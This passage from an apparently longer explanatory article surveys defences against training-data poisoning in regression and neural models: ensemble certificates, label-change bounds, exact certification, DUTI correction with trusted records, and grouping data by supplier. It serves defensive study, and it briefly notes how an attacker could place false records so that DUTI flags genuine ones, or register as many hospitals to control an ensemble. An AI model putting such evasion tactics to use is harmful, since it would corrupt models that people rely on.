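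The guarantee is also useful if the data are already poisoned. Deleting k false records counts as k changes, so a certificate for k changes means that a model trained without those records would also have predicted a rent within the range. This is true however plausible the false records look. But the certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from the stronger guarantee that a prediction is correct.

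The main drawback is that k can never exceed (T − 1)/2, so tolerating many false records requires many models, each trained on little data. Fitting a linear model to the loan data takes at least 89 records, so the 3,361 training records are enough for only 37 models. These could guarantee a prediction against at most 18 changes, or about 0.5% of the data, whereas the smallest attack in the 2026 experiments replaced 252 records.

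Hammoudeh and Lowd improved the guarantee by working out how many changes it takes to push each model past the limit. If each of the four models that predict lower rents needs two changes, an attacker must make four changes to move two models, and the guarantee rises from one change to three. They could check this only for deletions, by retraining each model with one record left out at a time.

In their tests, the strongest version guaranteed that half of the predictions would stay close to the true value with up to 1% of the training data deleted. "Close" meant within 15% for house prices in Ames, Iowa, and within three years for life expectancy. A simpler method, which takes the median label of a record's nearest neighbours, also covers additions. It guaranteed 30% of the Ames predictions with up to 4% of the data changed. Even without an attack, splitting the data reduced the share of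 accurate predictions by as much as 28% in some tests.

### Stronger guarantees against smaller changes

Guarantees are easier to obtain if the attacker can only alter labels slightly. A least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the features. For the letting agent's original four flats, the prediction for 60 square metres is

0.1 × 400 + 0.2 × 600 + 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 1,200 = 940.

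An attacker who can change any one rent by up to 100 euros can therefore move this prediction by at most 40 euros. If the attacker can change two rents, the limit is 70 euros. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (2022) gives exact guarantees of this kind for individual predictions when a fixed number of labels may be slightly wrong. These guarantees do not cover the stealthy attack of 2026, in which the attacker also chooses the features.

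*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) presents an efficient way to certify a least-squares fit against deletions. The method gave useful guarantees for economic data sets with hundreds of features and tens of thousands of records. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) adds evidence that limiting the influence of large residuals helps against deletions. In a study of satellite-measured night lights, reversing the conclusion took over 50% more deletions with Huber regression than with least squares. In a study of cash transfers, robust methods raised the number needed by a factor of roughly two to six.

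Neural networks need a different approach because their predictions are not a simple function of the labels. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates upper and lower limits for every weight at each training step, allowing for every permitted change to the data, and uses them to bound the model's error. On household electricity data, the bound on the MSE remained informative even when an attacker could alter all 10,000 records by a small amount.

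The bounds widen with each training step because the method allows for the worst change to each weight separately, even though no single set of false records could cause all those changes. The bounds are also looser for larger networks, for higher learning rates, and when the attacker can replace records entirely, which is closer to what the stealthy attack does. In tests on handwritten digits, an ensemble of 3,000 models gave stronger guarantees throughout, but it took about 20 hours to train and certify, while this method took a few seconds.

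Searching the whole training process for the exact worst attack is feasible only for very small problems. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) put the attacker's choices, the training steps and the final evaluation into one optimisation problem, which a solver can search completely. For a linear regression on 320 diabetes patients, they found the worst way to alter 50 labels by up to 0.5 each. The altered labels made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. However, the attack maximised the loss during training, not the error on new patients. In a classification test with 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when at most five labels could be changed.

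Exact calculations can handle larger problems if the attacker changes only labels and the model is an idealised, infinitely wide neural network. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many label changes each model in an ensemble could withstand, instead of assuming that a single change would ruin it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 10 models certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more label changes, at the median, than 1,000 models under the old assumption. Using fewer models would help with the loan data, where the number of records per model is the main obstacle. The result covers only classification with false labels, but Hammoudeh and Lowd's formula could use similar calculations for regression.

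### Correcting labels with trusted records

DUTI, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses trusted records to find errors in the rest of the data. It looks for the smallest changes to the training labels that would make the trained model agree with the trusted set. For regression, it minimises

c × (loss on trusted records) + (loss on relabelled training records) + γ × (average absolute label change),

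where the model is trained on the relabelled data. The constant c expresses confidence in the trusted records, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 100. A large γ makes changes expensive, so DUTI leaves most labels alone.

DUTI starts with a γ just small enough for some labels to change and halves it repeatedly, flagging more records each time. It stops when it has flagged as many as an expert is willing to check. Records flagged earlier rank as more suspicious, and the changed label is DUTI's suggested correction.

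Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 points along a wave with two peaks. They turned one peak upside down, which made 24 labels wrong, and supplied three trusted points near one side of it. DUTI flagged false labels across the whole peak. Two simpler methods found only those near the trusted points and missed about half. A defence that looks for outliers would struggle here, because the 24 false points form a consistent pattern.

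The test favoured DUTI by taking the trusted labels from the exact curve, without noise. Real trusted records contain natural variation. In the running example, a typical label misses the true line by 1.2, while the attack with 40% of points at 2σ shifts the prediction at x = 5 by only 1.6. With few trusted records and c = 100, DUTI could change correct labels to fit noise.

DUTI can also flag the wrong records. In a linear model, changing a label affects the slope most when the record is at either end of the feature range, so DUTI would start with the records near x = 5 and x = −5. The false points are there in the running example, but an attacker who placed them at 3 and −3 could cause DUTI to flag genuine records. Zhang and colleagues warn of other false alarms, for instance when a linear model cannot fit a curved relationship or when the training data barely cover the region of the trusted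 records. They recommend having an expert check the records DUTI flags.

### How many trusted records, and which ones?

The number of trusted records a defender needs depends on their x values. Suppose the defender has to decide between slopes of 0.80 and 0.49, the two that 20% poison can make indistinguishable, and wants to be right 95% of the time. Seven trusted records are enough if they lie at x = 5 and x = −5. If they are drawn at random from the genuine data, the defender needs about 20. If they all lie between x = −1 and x = 1, the defender needs nearly 500, because the two lines are close together there.

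A trusted set from one hospital or one district could have the same weakness as the records between −1 and 1. Even if every record in it is accurate, it may contain no information about the patients or houses whose predictions the attacker has changed. An attacker who knows which records are trusted could also try to leave the predictions for them unchanged.

A defender with enough trusted records can train on them alone. In the running example, which has a single weight, eight random trusted records give an average excess error of about 0.20, which matches the unavoidable error at a poison share of 20%. The excess grows with the number of weights, so a model with 89 weights, like the one for the loan data, would need around 700 trusted records to keep the excess similarly small relative to the noise. Combining trusted data with the larger data set is therefore most useful when there are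 too few trusted records to determine every weight but enough to expose a distortion.

In three classification tests, Zhang and colleagues used 40 trusted records alongside 340 training records for German loan applicants, 40 alongside 1,000 for incomes, and 160 alongside 400 for handwritten digits. The trusted set was therefore about 4% to 40% the size of the training set. None of these tests establishes a safe minimum for regression.

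### Knowing who supplied the data

Knowing where data came from can narrow down what an attacker could have changed. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) includes a guarantee for cases where only certain records may have wrong labels. If the letting agent knows that only the records for the two smallest flats came from an unreliable source, only those flats' weights matter, and the larger is 0.2. A 100-euro error in one of their rents can then move the prediction for 60 square metres by at most 20 euros, half the earlier limit.

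A defender could also divide the data by contributor before training an ensemble. If each of the 59 hospitals that contributed to the Warfarin data supplied enough patient records to train its own model, a dishonest hospital could corrupt only one of the 59 predictions, however many false records it submitted. The median would stay within the chosen range with up to 29 dishonest hospitals, provided that all 59 predictions were within it before the attack. But hospitals treat different populations, so their models' predictions would vary more than those of models trained on random parts of the data, and the guarantee would often be weaker.

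This arrangement depends on reliable identities, since an attacker who could register as 30 hospitals would control the median. It also depends on the suppliers failing independently. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues base their high poison shares on fleets of sensors with the same vulnerability. Dividing such data by device would not help, because one flaw could compromise most of the models. The defender would have to divide the data by manufacturer, which is impossible if there is only one. Digital signatures can prove which sensor sent a reading, but a hijacked sensor can still sign false readings.
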